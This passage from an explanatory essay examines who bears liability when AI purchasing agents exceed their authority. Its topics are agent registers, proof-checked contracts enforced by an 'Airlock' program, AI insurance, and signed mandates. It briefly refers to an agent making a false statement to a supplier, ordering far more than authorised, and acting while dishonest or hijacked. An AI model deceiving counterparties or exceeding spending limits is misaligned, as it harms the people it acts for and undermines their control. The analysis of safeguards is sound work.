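Some proposals would build the agent's authority into the systems it uses. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent register that ties each agent to one or more legally responsible persons. Machine-readable legal terms would define the agent's powers, and software would check its actions against those terms as it worked. The responsible person could also revoke the agent's authority.

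A register would tell the chair supplier whom to sue, which matters most when an agent hides whom it acts for. It would help less with an order from a known customer, where the supplier needs to know how much the agent may buy. It also would not protect a supplier that accepted orders from unregistered agents.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) addresses the size of the order directly. The parties write the limits in a formal language, and before each action the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects them. The action goes ahead only if a separate program, called the Airlock, checks the proof and finds it valid. Checking a proof is easy even if finding one is difficult, so nobody has to trust the agent.

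The system can enforce a total budget without setting a limit for each payment. In case 3, the first order brings the firm's spending to €3,800, within its €4,000 limit. The second would bring it to €7,600. The Airlock would block the second order because no valid proof exists that this total is within the limit. Ciliberto and colleagues have proved that the limits hold even if the agent is dishonest or someone has hijacked it, provided the Airlock is secure and the descriptions of the agent's tools are accurate.

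The main example is a family trip with a €2,000 budget, a rule that the family's passport may go only to the consulate, and hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Since no formula can decide whether a hotel is good, both sides agree in advance on an AI model whose rating will count. The family may still dislike a hotel that scores 8, but they cannot claim that the agent broke the contract.

A proof also cannot correct a badly written limit. If the chair firm had entered €4,000 for each order instead of €4,000 in total, the Airlock would have let all three orders through. Preventing the false statement in case 2 would be harder still, because the contract would need a rule about what the agent may tell the supplier, and something would have to judge whether each sentence was true.

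### Insurance that businesses can buy

Insurers already sell some cover for AI errors, though no law makes it compulsory. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, mainly for companies that supply them. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for businesses that face claims because an AI tool performed worse than expected. Such a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

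That kind of cover fits some of the chair cases poorly. An agent can order 200 chairs once and still perform as well as its insurer expected. The firm's loss is also the price of its own purchase, rather than a claim for harm it caused. The supplier's claim over the invented offer in case 2 is closer to what liability insurance normally covers, but the firm would still need to show that its agent had performed below the agreed standard.

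Firms' ordinary business insurance may not fill the gap. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies.

### When the counterparty can see the limit

If the firm's agent attaches a signed mandate for 20 chairs to its order for 200, the supplier can hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent was authorised to buy that many. The firm could also more easily show that the supplier should have known of the mistake, as Article 8 of the UN model law and some national rules on mistake require.

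Software that can read a signed mandate can easily compare its numbers with those in an order. A large online shop that accepts signed mandates should therefore make this comparison, and it has little excuse if its software accepts an order without opening the mandate. A carpenter who receives the order by email, however, may have no means of reading a mandate.

Visible limits can also count against the user. If the firm's signed mandate allows orders of up to €4,000 each, with no total, the supplier has good evidence that all three orders in case 3 were authorised. The firm's case would be stronger if the same limit were only a careless private setting, because the firm might then be able to argue about what the supplier should have suspected.

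If the agent sends the three orders to different suppliers, each supplier would see a valid mandate but not the other two orders. Only a payment service or another shared system that counts every order under the mandate could catch the problem, so it makes more sense to put the duty to check there than on the suppliers.

Showing the limit weakens the buyer's position in negotiations, as it did for the simulated buyers that disclosed their budgets. A supplier that can see a €4,000 limit has less reason to accept €3,800. Wagman suggests that others should be able to verify the relevant limits without unnecessarily seeing the user's private instructions. For example, a payment service could tell the supplier only whether an order is within the mandate. It would also have to restrict repeated attempts, or the supplier could find the limit by raising its price until the service refused.

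The supplier would then know less about the firm's budget but could rely more safely on the answer. If the payment service wrongly approved an order for 200 chairs, the supplier would have a strong claim to keep the sale, and the dispute would be between the firm and the payment service. Their contract would need to specify who pays for such an error.

Wagman points to the card industry's switch from magnetic stripes to chips as a precedent. The card networks made whichever party had not adopted chips bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule for agents could put the loss on a provider that sends no mandate or a shop that ignores one. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the standards will agree on liability, because each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. The card networks were able to impose the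 chip rule on banks and shops that needed to accept their cards, and they may have enough influence to do the same for agents' purchases by card. But a firm that orders chairs by email and pays on invoice would need to agree on such a rule with its supplier.
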